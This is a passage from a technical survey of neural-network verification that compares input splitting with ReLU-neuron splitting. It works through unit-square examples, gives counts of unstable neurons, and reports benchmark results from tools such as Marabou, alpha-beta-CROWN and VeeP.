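with coefficients rounded to two places. In the left half, re-evaluating this function lowers the upper limit of q from 1.3 to about 0.47. The verifier does notice that b and c are inactive, because the functions stored for first-layer neurons are exact, but the function for q still treats both as unstable. A new propagation gives q = −1. More splitting can't replace the new propagation either. At the point x = 0.5, y = 1, the stored function is itself about 0.47, so any box that contains this point leaves q unstable, however small the box is.

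Bunel and colleagues measured the same difference on real networks. They repeatedly shrank boxes centred on the input with the lowest output and computed a lower bound on the output at each size. Rebuilding the whole relaxation each time gave tighter bounds than keeping the old constraints and changing only the input limits. The advantage was larger on a deep ACAS Xu network than on a shallow network trained to predict vehicle collisions.

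However, propagating the bounds again is slow. The coefficients for each neuron depend on the limits of all unstable ReLUs before it, so the verifier has to work through the layers in order. Kern and colleagues note that the number of backward passes grows with the square of the number of layers in methods that trace each neuron back to the inputs. Zhou and colleagues report timings for a network with three intermediate layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, of which 800 to 1,600 were unstable. Propagating the bounds again can take 10 seconds per subproblem, while re-evaluating the stored functions takes 0.3 seconds. In the time needed for one new propagation, the verifier could re-evaluate about 33 boxes, roughly as many as five rounds of halving produce, although for a neuron like q, none of these re-evaluations might help.

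Because this update takes so much computation, many fast verifiers skip it when they split neurons. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) describes a verifier that computes the limits of the hidden neurons once, at the start. After each split, it changes the limits only for the neuron it has just split, because recomputing the rest at every step was "too costly" on the networks tested. The other hidden neurons keep looser limits, but the verifier can work through many more subproblems, which worked better for most of the networks.

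This choice also affects comparisons between input splits and neuron splits. Splitting b can stabilize q, as shown above, but a verifier that doesn't recompute its limits after the split will still list q as unstable. Input-splitting verifiers usually run a full propagation on every new box, partly because the networks they handle tend to be small. Some of the advantage of input splits in deeper layers therefore comes from the recomputation, and a neuron-splitting verifier could gain part of it by also recomputing its limits after each split.

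The results of Bunel and colleagues suggest that recomputing all intermediate bounds after each split is worth the extra time on small networks but not on large ones. They compared Planet, an existing neuron-splitting tool, with their own method, reluBaB, which uses the same relaxation and the same kind of split but recomputes these bounds every time. On ACAS Xu, reluBaB averaged 1.69 seconds per subproblem and Planet averaged 0.0015, though some of this gap may come from differences in software. Despite being about 1,000 times slower per subproblem, reluBaB solved considerably more properties because it needed far fewer subproblems. On MNIST, however, it was among the neuron-splitting tools that solved none of the easier properties.

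A partial update can be a good compromise. On a set of small synthetic networks with strongly correlated neurons, the same researchers solved linear programs for just one layer after each split and used bounds that take less computation for the other layers. This worked better than solving linear programs for every layer or for none.

### What tighter bounds leave for input splits

A better bounding method can remove apparent instability before the verifier makes any split. For neuron s, the triangles on the whole square give ReLU(y − x) ≤ (y − x + 1)/2 and ReLU(x − y) ≤ (x − y + 1)/2. When these bounds are added, x and y cancel, so the two ReLUs sum to at most 1 and s is at most −0.2. The same proof took four boxes with interval arithmetic.

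Triangles don't remove all apparent instability, because each one adds some error of its own. Hjort and Rezine's network for the larger of x and y shows this if its output, minus 1.2, becomes the pre-activation of another neuron:

g = x + ReLU(y − x) − 1.2.

The value of g is never above −0.2. But on the whole square, interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 0.8 and the triangle relaxation gives 0.3, so g looks unstable with either method.

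Suppose the verifier now halves only x. With interval arithmetic, any strip of width w gives g an upper limit of w − 0.2, so w must be at most 0.2. Repeated halving first achieves this at a width of 0.125, which takes eight strips. With triangles, the left half of the square already has an upper limit of about −0.03. The right half has a limit of 0.13, which is too high, but halving it again gives limits of −0.05 and 0, which are both low enough, so three boxes are sufficient. In each of these boxes, y − x still takes both signs, so the verifier has fixed g without fixing the ReLU that feeds it.

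The number of neurons that an input split stabilizes is a poor measure of the split unless the bounding method is also known. With plain intervals, many of the newly stable neurons may be ones that a tighter method would have proved stable on the original box. When the bounds are tight, more of the remaining unstable neurons really are active for some inputs in the box and inactive for others, and these usually stay unstable in at least one child after a split.

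*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) also notes that repeated halving is inefficient when a network has many inputs. In that case, it is even more important to use better bounds to rule out ReLUs that only appear unstable. On a 784-pixel image, each halving narrows the range of only one of the many pixels that loosen the bounds, whereas a tighter relaxation improves the bounds for all of them at once.

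## How many neurons stay unstable at each box width

As an input box narrows, neurons become stable at different widths, depending on how close each neuron's boundary is to the box's centre. For the first layer, one round of bound propagation gives the number of unstable neurons at every smaller width. For deeper layers, researchers have to measure the number at each width.

### A count that rises in steps

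Suppose that the centre of the box stays fixed and every half-width is multiplied by the same factor t, so that t = 1 is the original box and t = 0 is a single point. The central value of a first-layer neuron stays at the same distance m from zero, but the furthest z can get from that value shrinks from R to tR. The neuron is therefore unstable exactly when

t > m/R.

Each neuron has its own threshold m/R, and the number of unstable neurons at scale t is the number of thresholds below t, so it rises in steps as t grows. The threshold equals the absolute value of the neuron's polarity in the original box, so a verifier that has computed l and u once can find the number of unstable first-layer neurons at every t.

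The four neurons on the unit square show how much the curve depends on the centre. The table gives their thresholds around two different points, with half-widths of 0.5t in both cases:

| Centre | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.5, y = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0 |
| x = 0.3, y = 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The boundary of d passes through the first centre, so d is unstable there at every width above zero. At t = 0.3, three neurons are unstable around the first centre and only one around the second.

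If the thresholds near zero are evenly spread, the number of them below t is proportional to t. In a layer of 50 neurons with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 10 would be unstable at t = 0.2 and 5 at t = 0.1, so halving every input's range would halve the count. This rule fails if many thresholds are close together.

### Why deeper layers can rise faster

In a deeper layer, the range of z need not shrink in proportion to t. For example, take the second-layer neuron q = ReLU(b) + ReLU(c) − 1. Around the centre of the square, b and c are both inactive up to t = 0.24, so q is constant at −1. Then b becomes unstable, and the upper limit of q starts to rise by 2.5 per unit of t. When this limit reaches zero at t = 0.64, q becomes unstable. Beyond t = 0.73, c also contributes and the limit rises by 4 per unit.

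Relaxation error has a similar effect when the verifier uses linear bounds. For a first-layer neuron, l and u are tR below and above the central value, so the largest gap in the triangle is

(t²R² − m²)/(2tR)

once t passes the threshold, and zero before that. For neuron b the gap is 1.18 at t = 1, 0.48 at t = 0.5 and 0.02 at t = 0.25. The first halving removes 59% of the error and the second removes 95% of what is left. In the other direction, a growing box adds error faster than it adds width. This error widens the intervals in later layers, which can make more neurons unstable and add further error.

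Measurements by Xiao and colleagues are consistent with this. Their small convolutional network for MNIST has 3,136 ReLUs in the first layer, 1,568 in the second and 100 in the third. When each pixel could change by 0.1, linear programs found that on average about 2% of the ReLUs in the first layer, 12% in the second and 32% in the third were unstable. Every neuron is stable at width zero, so the unstable share must have risen faster on average in the deeper layers. These shares are only a rough guide because Xiao and colleagues had already removed some ReLUs that rarely switched.

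### Steps in a small network

*Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2022) plots the number of unstable neurons against the size of the input set and finds a step function. The example network has two inputs and three hidden layers of three ReLUs each. Both inputs range from 0.6 to 0.6 + δ, so the box grows from a corner rather than from its centre. The verifier uses DeepPoly, which computes linear bounds for each neuron.

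One first-layer neuron computes 1 − x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs. Its interval runs from 1 − δ to 1 + δ, so it becomes unstable when δ passes 1. A second neuron follows when δ passes 2. The table shows how this affects the computed margin, which is the lower bound on the correct class's score minus the highest upper bound on any other class's score:

| δ | Unstable neurons | Computed margin |
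|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 3.8 − δ |
| 2 to 2.5 | 2 | 6.2 − 2.2δ |

As the box widens, the margin falls in a straight line until another neuron becomes unstable, and then it falls more steeply. In a large network, neurons become unstable so soon after one another that these line segments look like a smooth curve. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen found that an exponential function fits this curve well on larger image classifiers, but they show the number of unstable neurons only for the small network.

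The tool VeeP verifies sets of images that differ in a feature such as brightness or hue. A single number controls each feature, so splitting inputs is practical even for an image with many thousands of pixels. VeeP looks for the most efficient size, δ, for each part. For small parts, analysis time is roughly constant, so increasing δ verifies more inputs in the same time. For larger parts, the time grows roughly as exp(βδ) for some constant β. The amount verified per second is then proportional to δ·exp(−βδ), which is highest at δ = 1/β, provided that the proof succeeds at that size. Without a time limit, VeeP was 4.4 times as fast as repeated halving, which wastes time on parts that are too large to prove.

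### Counts on image classifiers

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) contains some of the earliest detailed counts of unstable neurons. Its verifier applies interval arithmetic, then solves linear programs for the neurons that still look unstable. The table shows averages per MNIST image when each pixel can change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. "Certified" training minimizes a provable bound on the worst-case error, while "adversarial" training uses images altered to cause mistakes.

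| Network | Training | All ReLUs | Unstable | Share | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | Certified | 4,804 | 121 | 2.5% | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional | Adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 11.4% | 135.7 |
| Large convolutional | Certified | 48,064 | 312 | 0.6% | 46.3 |
| Two layers of 200 | Adversarial | 400 | 55 | 13.8% | 3.7 |
| One layer of 500 | Certified | 500 | 298 | 59.5% | 312.4 |

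The first two networks have the same architecture, but the second has 4.5 times as many unstable ReLUs and takes about 39 times as long, a difference Tjeng and colleagues describe as two orders of magnitude. The number of subproblems differs even more, averaging 750 for the second network and 1.9 for the first. The first network needs almost no search, so nearly all of its 3.5 seconds go into computing bounds. The solver had a limit of 20 minutes per image, which left about 3% of the images undecided for the second network, so a complete run would have taken longer.

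These counts all use the same width, but the same researchers also trained separate copies of the small convolutional network for wider boxes. The average number of unstable ReLUs was 116 at a width of 0.2, 151 at 0.3 and 173 at 0.4. The count at 0.4 was only 43% higher than at 0.1, but each count comes from a network trained to be stable at that width, so the increase could be different in a single fixed network. This training also reduced accuracy. The error rate on unaltered images rose from 1.9% for the network trained at 0.1 to 26.1% for the one trained at 0.4.

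Tjeng and colleagues took three networks trained for pixel changes of up to 0.1, kept them fixed, and varied how much the pixels could change. The number of unstable ReLUs rose with the width in all three, but only the small convolutional network with certified training had a sharp jump, just beyond 0.102. Certified training probably moved many of its neurons' thresholds just past the training width, so that they became unstable almost together. The proportional rule's assumption of an even spread clearly does not hold for this network.

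In another experiment, they verified the same network at a width of 0.1 but computed the neuron bounds as if every pixel could take any value from 0 to 1. The average number of subproblems rose from 1.9 to 650, and the time spent solving the MILP rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds. Wide bounds contribute to these increases by leaving more neurons unstable and by loosening the relaxation of each unstable neuron.

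Counts of unstable neurons from different bounding methods are not directly comparable. In Xiao and colleagues' layer-by-layer comparison, interval arithmetic gave a total about 15% higher than linear programs did for the same network and box width.

### Training networks for stability

Xiao and colleagues used these findings to train networks that are easier to verify. For each neuron, they add a penalty to the training objective:

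−tanh(1 + u·l).

The product u·l is negative for an unstable neuron and positive for a stable one whose limits are both nonzero. The penalty is close to 1 when the interval extends far on both sides of zero, and close to −1 when the neuron is clearly stable. It changes smoothly, unlike a count of unstable neurons, so training can gradually reduce it. The limits come from interval arithmetic, so the penalty also affects some neurons that look unstable but are actually stable.

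The table compares networks trained with and without this penalty. The counts and solving times are averages per image. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 input values each.

| Data and width | Unstable, before → after | Solving time (s), before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 278 → 101 | 6.4 → 0.5 | 98.9% → 98.7% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 198 → 108 | 9.4 → 1.1 | 98.4% → 98.1% |
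| MNIST, 0.3 | 161 → 102 | 11.8 → 2.8 | 97.8% → 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 360 → 234 | 21.8 → 13.5 | 64.6% → 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 666 → 54 | 82.9 → 22.3 | 50.7% → 40.5% |

On MNIST, the penalty made solving 4 to 13 times as fast and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Accuracy fell more on CIFAR-10. At the larger width, the penalty removed 92% of the unstable neurons but lowered accuracy by 10 points. The verifier could still prove more images robust within two minutes, 20% instead of 7%, mainly because fewer runs hit the time limit.

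The networks labelled "before" had already gone through several steps that made them easier to verify. For MNIST at a width of 0.1, the full sequence was:

| Training steps so far | Unstable ReLUs | Solving time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1,518 | 2,970 |
| + a penalty on the size of the weights | 505 | 22.0 |
| + setting tiny weights to zero | 503 | 11.7 |
| + removing ReLUs that rarely switch | 278 | 6.4 |
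| + the stability penalty | 101 | 0.5 |

The first row is not fully comparable with the others because it covers only 100 images and has a time limit of an hour per image instead of two minutes. Setting tiny weights to zero removed only about two unstable neurons, but it nearly halved the solving time because the solver had fewer variables to handle.

### How well the count predicts solving time

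For similar networks at the same box width, fewer unstable neurons usually mean faster solving, but the speedup is far smaller than the worst case suggests. Reducing the number of unstable neurons from 278 to 101 divides the number of possible activation patterns by 2^177 but made solving only 13 times as fast.

The link between the number of unstable ReLUs and solving time is much weaker across different widths and networks. Without the stability penalty, the MNIST networks have fewer unstable neurons at larger widths (278, 198 and 161), but their solving times go up. Tjeng and colleagues verified a CIFAR-10 network with 1,906 possibly unstable ReLUs in an average of 15 seconds, while their single-layer MNIST network, with 298, took 312 seconds. All 298 really do switch, because interval bounds are exact in the first layer. The verifier also couldn't rule out any wrong digits in advance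 for the MNIST network, but it ruled out about seven of the nine wrong classes for the CIFAR-10 network. Xiao and colleagues also report that some problems took a long time despite having few unstable ReLUs.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, looked for other causes of difficulty. They ran five verifiers on 225 problems that they had constructed to be provably robust, as well as on two existing image benchmarks. For each problem they measured the share of unstable ReLUs under interval arithmetic. They also estimated how many inputs the output margin is sensitive to, using the ratio

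(sum of absolute slopes)² / (sum of squared slopes),

where each slope is the rate at which the margin changes with one input. The ratio is 1 if only one input matters, and r if r inputs matter equally. When it was small, the share of unstable neurons had little effect on how often the verifiers ran out of time. Troxell and colleagues suggest that splitting can quickly isolate the few inputs that matter. If so, a high count may be less of a problem for input splitting when only a few inputs affect the result.

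Results also depend on the verifier. In one group of 14 problems, Troxell and colleagues paired unstable neurons so that at least one in each pair is always active. A verifier that treats the neurons independently misses this dependency. On the same networks and boxes, PyRAT solved all 14 problems in an average of 21 seconds, while NeuralSAT solved six and Marabou solved two.

*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence that stable neurons speed up a search. Its tool, VeriStable, splits neurons and can pause during the search to tighten the limits of neurons that are close to stable. On 51 hard MNIST problems, a version that explored several branches in parallel solved 14 within 15 minutes each, and adding the tightening step raised this to 38. The step found more stable neurons early in the search than later, which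 Duong and colleagues attribute to its starting with the neurons whose limits are closest to zero. This result concerns depth in a neuron-splitting search, so it does not show how the number of unstable neurons changes as input boxes shrink.

Even a network with one hidden layer can be hard to verify if its boundaries are badly placed. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, encodes logic puzzles as ReLU networks over a box where every input runs from 0 to 1. Three in four neurons switch where one input equals 0.5, so their boundaries pass through the centre of the box and their thresholds are zero. Small random changes to the weights would move these boundaries off the centre, but Soltanalian proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no complete verifier is fast on average over such changes for every starting network.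 The theorem concerns specially built networks, and ordinary trained ones may be much easier to verify.

### From one data point to a whole box

The counts for image classifiers describe boxes around individual images. A verifier that splits inputs must instead cover the whole original box with smaller boxes, some of which will inevitably lie on neuron boundaries. Counts around images may also be lower than elsewhere, since robust training encourages neurons to be stable specifically around the training images.

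The four neurons on the unit square show the difference. Suppose that a verifier divides the square into equal cells and counts the unstable neurons in each one:

| Cells | Width of each cell | Average unstable | Most in any cell | Cells with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2 | 4 | 0% |
| 16 | 1/4 | 1 | 3 | 38% |
| 64 | 1/8 | 0.53 | 3 | 59% |
| 256 | 1/16 | 0.26 | 2 | 77% |

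The average number of unstable neurons per cell falls almost exactly in proportion to the width, even with only four neurons, because averaging over all the cells smooths out the steps that appear around a single centre. The highest count falls more slowly, because boundaries that cross or run close together can share a cell. Cells in the middle of a stable region reach zero early, and the verifier can stop splitting them. An adaptive search therefore spends more and more of its time on cells with above-average counts, unless the bounds there are already good enough to prove the property.

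The total work can grow even as the average number of unstable neurons per box falls. In the table, the number of unstable neurons summed over all boxes rises from 4 to 67. Dividing each of d inputs into k intervals gives k^d boxes, and the number that a typical first-layer boundary crosses grows as k^(d−1). ACAS Xu has five inputs, so halving all of them multiplies the total number of boxes by 32 and the number crossed by a typical boundary by about 16.

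## Why some neurons stay unstable after many input splits

Repeated halving lowers the average number of unstable neurons per box, but some neurons stay unstable in some boxes however many cuts the verifier makes. One reason is that a neuron's boundary has to pass through some of the boxes, whatever their size. The other is that when a neuron depends on many inputs, cutting one of them barely narrows the neuron's interval.

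### Cells that a boundary must cross

Neuron d from the unit square computes z = y − x, so its boundary is the diagonal. Halving both input ranges k times makes a grid of 2^k by 2^k cells. The diagonal crosses the interior of the 2^k cells where x and y cover the same range, and it touches other cells only at a corner. In each cell it crosses, y − x takes both signs, so no bounding method can make d stable there. Each further round of halving doubles the number of unstable cells, even though they make up half as large a share of the grid.

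With more inputs, the first rounds achieve less. The table compares d with a five-input neuron whose weights are all the same size and whose boundary also passes through the centre of the box:

| Rounds of halving | Unstable cells, two inputs | Share | Unstable cells, five inputs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 1 | 100% | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 30 of 32 | 94% |
| 2 | 4 of 16 | 25% | 580 of 1,024 | 57% |
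| 3 | 8 of 64 | 13% | 9,680 of 32,768 | 30% |
| 4 | 16 of 256 | 6% | 156,480 of 1,048,576 | 15% |

To see where the 30 in the second row comes from, suppose that every weight is 1 and every input runs from −1 to 1. After one round, each input is in either its negative or its positive half. The sum has a fixed sign only if all five inputs are in the same half, which happens in two of the 32 cells, leaving 30 where the neuron is unstable. In later rounds, the growth factor falls towards the usual 16 per round.

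*Cells in the box and a hyperplane* (Bárány and Frankl, 2020) bounds the number of cells that one boundary can cut. If each of n inputs is split into K intervals, a hyperplane can cut at most about V·K^(n−1) of the K^n cells, where V depends only on n and lies between √n and √(2n). V is 2 for two inputs and about 3 for five. On a fine grid, one boundary therefore cuts at most about V/K of the cells.

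*Piercing the chessboard* (2021) uses such counts to bound how many hyperplanes it takes to cut every cell. With n ≥ 4 inputs, each split into K intervals, it takes at least about K/√(2n) hyperplanes. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 50 neurons in its first layer, so once each input has more than about 158 intervals, at least one cell must contain no first-layer boundary. This is a worst-case guarantee, and stable cells usually appear with far fewer intervals, as they did with the four neurons on the unit square.

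A verifier can stop splitting a cell once neuron d is stable there, so it doesn't have to build the whole grid. If it splits only the cells on the diagonal, ten rounds produce 3,070 boxes instead of about a million. Neuron d is still unstable in 1,024 of them, whereas a single neuron split produces two parts and makes d stable in both.

### The larger of two inputs

A neuron that stays unstable is a problem only if it keeps the verifier from proving the property. Hjort and Rezine argue that this can happen, using their network that computes the larger of x and y as x + max(0, y − x). The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1 on the unit square.

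Suppose that the verifier keeps halving x and follows the part nearest 1. After k cuts, x runs from 1 − 2^−k to 1, and y still runs from 0 to 1. The difference y − x then runs from −1 to 2^−k, so the neuron is still unstable. The upper edge of its triangle is

(y − x + 1)/(2^k + 1).

Adding x gives an upper bound on the output, which is largest where x and y are both 1. There it equals

1 + 1/(2^k + 1).

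The bound is 1.5 with no cuts, 1.2 after two, about 1.03 after five and about 1.001 after ten, but it never reaches 1. Cutting y towards 1 as well lowers the bound further, but after k cuts of x and j cuts of y it still exceeds 1 by 1/(2^k + 2^j). The output bound printed in the paper for this case leaves out a term and is slightly too high. Hjort and Rezine conclude that tools which halve one input at a time "have difficulties terminating at all" on networks like this one.

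The conclusion is right for the property as stated, but it depends on the property being exactly tight, because the excess shrinks towards zero. If the requirement were that the output never exceeds 1.01, seven cuts of x would bring the bound in the last strip down to about 1.008. A verifier that halves only x, and stops splitting a strip once its bound is low enough, would finish with 75 strips.

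Halving both inputs works far better. In the first round, the neuron is stable in the two off-diagonal quarters, so the bounds there are exact. In the lower left quarter the neuron is unstable, but the output is at most 0.75. Only the quarter that contains the corner (1, 1) is left, and the next round splits it with the same result. Each round leaves one open box, and the excess in that box is half its width. Six rounds and 19 boxes are enough for a limit of 1.01, and nine rounds and 28 boxes are enough for 1.001. In the 19-box proof, the neuron is still unstable in seven boxes, but the bound is within the limit in all of them.

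The same argument covers any ReLU network if the verifier recomputes all its bounds on every new box. Suppose the output f is everywhere at least some positive amount, called the slack. On a small enough box, even interval arithmetic gives an output range no wider than the slack. The lower end of that range can't be negative, because the range contains values of f, which are at least the slack. So a finite number of input splits is always enough to prove a property with positive slack, even if many neurons remain unstable.

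The number of input splits needed can grow quickly as the slack shrinks. If the slack is ten times smaller, the boxes may have to be ten times narrower in every direction, which means up to 10^n times as many boxes with n inputs, or 100,000 times as many with five. The max(x, y) network avoids this growth because its bound is critical only near one corner. Verification is hard when a property is nearly tight along a long stretch of a neuron's boundary. A trained network is unlikely to meet a requirement with a slack of exactly zero, but a very small slack can be almost as hard for a verifier.

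### One input among many

The number of inputs also limits how much each split helps, even when the slack is large. If a first-layer neuron depends equally on n inputs, each contributes 1/n of the width of the neuron's interval. Halving one input's range therefore narrows the interval by a fraction 1/(2n), which is 10% for five inputs and about 0.06% for 784.

To narrow the 784-input neuron's interval by 10%, the verifier has to halve 157 different inputs. Halving all of them across the whole box produces 2^157 parts, or about 2 × 10^47. For a neuron with five inputs, halving one input gives the same reduction and produces two parts.

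Making the neuron stable is no easier. In the more favourable child, a cut moves one limit of z by 1/n of the half-width. If the neuron has a polarity of 0.5, the limit nearer zero has to move by half the half-width. With 784 inputs, this takes at least 392 cuts of different inputs, all on the favourable side, compared with three cuts for five inputs. If the boundary passes through the centre of the box, halving all 784 inputs once leaves the neuron unstable in all but two of the 2^784 boxes, for the same reason that it stayed unstable in 30 of 32 boxes with five inputs.

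According to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), the inputs of a large network are often closely interconnected, so the verifier has to split several of them before precision improves. A ReLU usually depends on many inputs, and splitting it restricts all of them at once.

Real neurons don't weight their inputs equally, so splitting a few influential inputs can narrow a neuron's interval much more than the equal-weight case suggests. Suppose ten of the 784 inputs account for half of a neuron's half-width. Halving the ranges of those ten narrows the interval by a quarter and produces 1,024 boxes. With equal weights, the same reduction would require halving the ranges of 392 inputs. The widths of the inputs matter as much as the weights. If the property fixes most pixels, only the few that vary need splitting, whatever the size of the image.

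However, the verifier has to split inputs that affect many neurons, and the ten inputs that dominate one neuron may hardly affect the next. Convolutional networks are an extreme case, because a first-layer neuron with a 3-by-3 filter on a greyscale image reads only nine pixels. If the weights are equal, halving one pixel's range narrows the neuron's interval by almost 6%. But most neurons in that layer don't read that pixel, so the split doesn't narrow their intervals.

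Even with five inputs, the choice of what to split can greatly affect the number of subproblems. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, score each input by its half-width times the rate at which the computed set of possible outputs grows with that half-width. They score unstable neurons in a similar way and split whichever input or neuron has the highest score. An alternative rule uses the network's slopes at the centre of the box, which ignore relaxation error. On ACAS Xu, the slope-based rule needed 8,581 subproblems on average, while their rule needed 620. Both rules can also split neurons, so the difference doesn't come from the choice of input alone.

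### Marabou's comparison of the two strategies

Wu and colleagues tested how the number of inputs affects input splits and ReLU splits. Their tool, Marabou, divides a problem into as many parts as there are processors and gives each part a time limit. If a part runs out of time, Marabou divides it into four and gives each piece 1.5 times as long. One version splits the input ranges, and the other splits on the ReLU with polarity closest to zero among the first 5% of those still unfixed.

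The experiment covered three groups of networks. The first was ACAS Xu, with four properties on each of 45 networks. The second, TinyTaxiNet, estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image of 128 or 2,048 pixels. The third consisted of MNIST networks with 100 to 400 neurons. Both versions had eight processor cores and an hour per problem, while a baseline that didn't divide the problem in advance had one core. The table shows the number of problems solved, with the average time per solved problem in brackets:

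| Problems | Inputs | Baseline, one core | Dividing inputs | Dividing on ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (180) | 5 | 141 (529 s) | 175 (308 s) | 170 (294 s) |
| TinyTaxiNet (200) | 128 or 2,048 | 175 (220 s) | 144 (180 s) | 181 (130 s) |
| MNIST (300) | 784 | 151 (442 s) | 97 (414 s) | 203 (308 s) |
| All (680) | | 467 (385 s) | 416 (288 s) | 554 (246 s) |

On ACAS Xu, dividing inputs solved slightly more problems than dividing on ReLUs. On the image networks, dividing inputs solved 241 of the 500 problems, while the baseline solved 326 without dividing and with an eighth as many cores. Dividing on ReLUs solved 384. The counts are a better guide than the averages, which cover different sets of problems.

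The input-dividing version did worse only at proofs. On MNIST, it proved 78 properties to the baseline's 140, but found 19 counterexamples to the baseline's 11. One box can be enough to find a counterexample, whereas a proof requires the verifier to check every box. Wu and colleagues also observed that for many possible splits, one or both parts took about as long to solve as the original problem, or longer. If a split hardly narrows any intervals, the verifier does the same work twice.

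The experiment provides limited evidence about splitting in general. Whichever way Marabou divided the problem, it ran the same solver on each part, and that solver splits neurons itself. The experiment therefore compares ways of dividing work among processors, and even the "input" version relied on neuron splits. The solver was also slow. Marabou needed 48,954 seconds to prove 130 ACAS Xu properties by dividing inputs, while Neurify, a tool that splits input ranges on ACAS Xu and computes bounds on each box quickly, proved 133 in a total of 1,438 seconds.

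### What faster hardware has changed

Marabou itself has since adopted this pattern as a default setting. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) report in *Marabou 2.0* that when the tool divides a problem among processors, it splits input ranges only if there are ten inputs or fewer. PyRAT similarly splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, according to its tool description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

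Newer measurements mostly concern speed. Zhou and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN with input splits on three benchmarks. This verifier processes many boxes at once on a graphics processor. On ACAS Xu, it used about 7 million subproblems and proved 138 properties in 281 seconds total. On a benchmark of stability properties for neural controllers, it used 142 million subproblems and proved 40 properties in 115 seconds. They tested neuron splits on a separate set of image networks, so their results don't compare the two kinds of split directly.

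A proof can be hard even when the network has few inputs. For one controller of a two-dimensional quadrotor model, α,β-CROWN failed to finish within three days. It succeeded only after Zhou and colleagues added a step that trims already-proved regions from each box, and the best version still needed about 22 hours and 1.1 billion subproblems.

Doubling the speed of bounding allows only one more level of halving in the same time. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes Scepter, which prepares specialized code once per network and reuses it on every box. Scepter was 3.37 times as fast as an existing bounding library on 32 quadrotor-controller stability problems that both could solve, so it would allow fewer than two extra levels.

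The 142 million subproblems in the stability benchmark are enough for about 27 levels of halving in a single problem. With five inputs, 27 levels can halve every input five times, which makes each box 32 times narrower in every direction. With 784 equally important pixels as inputs, the same 27 levels can halve 27 pixels once each, which narrows a first-layer neuron's interval by less than 2%.

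## When to stop splitting inputs and start splitting neurons

A verifier can make only a limited number of splits, so it has to choose between splitting inputs and splitting neurons. Some verifiers choose once, based on the size of the problem. Others start by splitting inputs and pass each box to a neuron-splitting solver once enough neurons are stable. Counting activation patterns gives a first idea of when an input split is worth making, but the count leaves out several factors that matter in practice.

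### A count of activation patterns

A box with U unstable neurons has at most 2^U activation patterns. Suppose that an input split leaves one child with p fewer unstable neurons and the other with q fewer. Together, the children have at most 2^(U−p) + 2^(U−q) patterns, which is no more than the parent's 2^U exactly when

2^−p + 2^−q ≤ 1.

If q is zero, the second term is 1, so the total rises however many unstable neurons the other child loses. To avoid this, both children must lose at least one. A neuron split always meets this condition because the neuron it splits is stable in both children.

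In the four-neuron example on the unit square, neither input split passes the test:

| Split | Unstable neurons in the two parts | Patterns, at most |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 (undivided) | 16 |
| Halve x | 2 and 4 | 4 + 16 = 20 |
| Halve y | 3 and 4 | 8 + 16 = 24 |
| Any neuron | 3 and 3 | 8 + 8 = 16 |
| Any neuron, using what it implies for the others | 2 and 3 | 4 + 8 = 12 |

Input splits do better when there are many unstable neurons and few inputs. Suppose that halving all n inputs once halves the number of unstable neurons in every resulting box. The round produces 2^n boxes with at most 2^(U/2) patterns each, so it lowers the total when n + U/2 is less than U, or

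U > 2n.

For a network the size of ACAS Xu, with five inputs and 300 ReLUs that all start out unstable, the model gives these totals:

| Rounds of halving | Boxes | Unstable neurons per box | Patterns in total, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 2^300 |
| 1 | 2^5 | 150 | 2^155 |
| 3 | 2^15 | 37.5 | 2^52.5 |
| 4 | 2^20 | 18.8 | 2^38.8 |
| 5 | 2^25 | 9.4 | 2^34.4 |
| 6 | 2^30 | 4.7 | 2^34.7 |
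| 7 | 2^35 | 2.3 | 2^37.3 |

The best time to switch to splitting neurons is after five rounds of input splits, when about nine unstable neurons remain in each box. With 784 inputs, even the first round is worthwhile only if more than 1,568 neurons are unstable, so it would not be worthwhile for the same 300 neurons.

The assumption that every box improves equally is optimistic. The unit square has four unstable neurons and two inputs, so under the model a full round should leave the count at 16 patterns. But the four quarters have 2, 1, 1 and 4 unstable neurons, which allows 4 + 2 + 2 + 16 = 24 patterns. The average is two unstable neurons per quarter, as in the model, but the quarter where all four neurons stay unstable accounts for most of the patterns.

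### Where the count misleads

Many activation patterns never occur. Four neurons have 16 possible patterns, but four lines divide a plane into at most 11 regions, and the four neurons on the square produce only nine. The gap widens quickly with more neurons. Fifty first-layer neurons have 2^50 possible patterns, about 10^15, but with five inputs they can produce at most 2,369,936 regions.

Input splits look no better if we count regions instead of patterns. A cut divides each region it crosses in two and leaves the others whole, so the total can't fall. Halving x raises the total from 9 to 12, and halving y raises it to 13. Splitting one of the four neurons keeps it at 9, because the cut runs along a border between regions.

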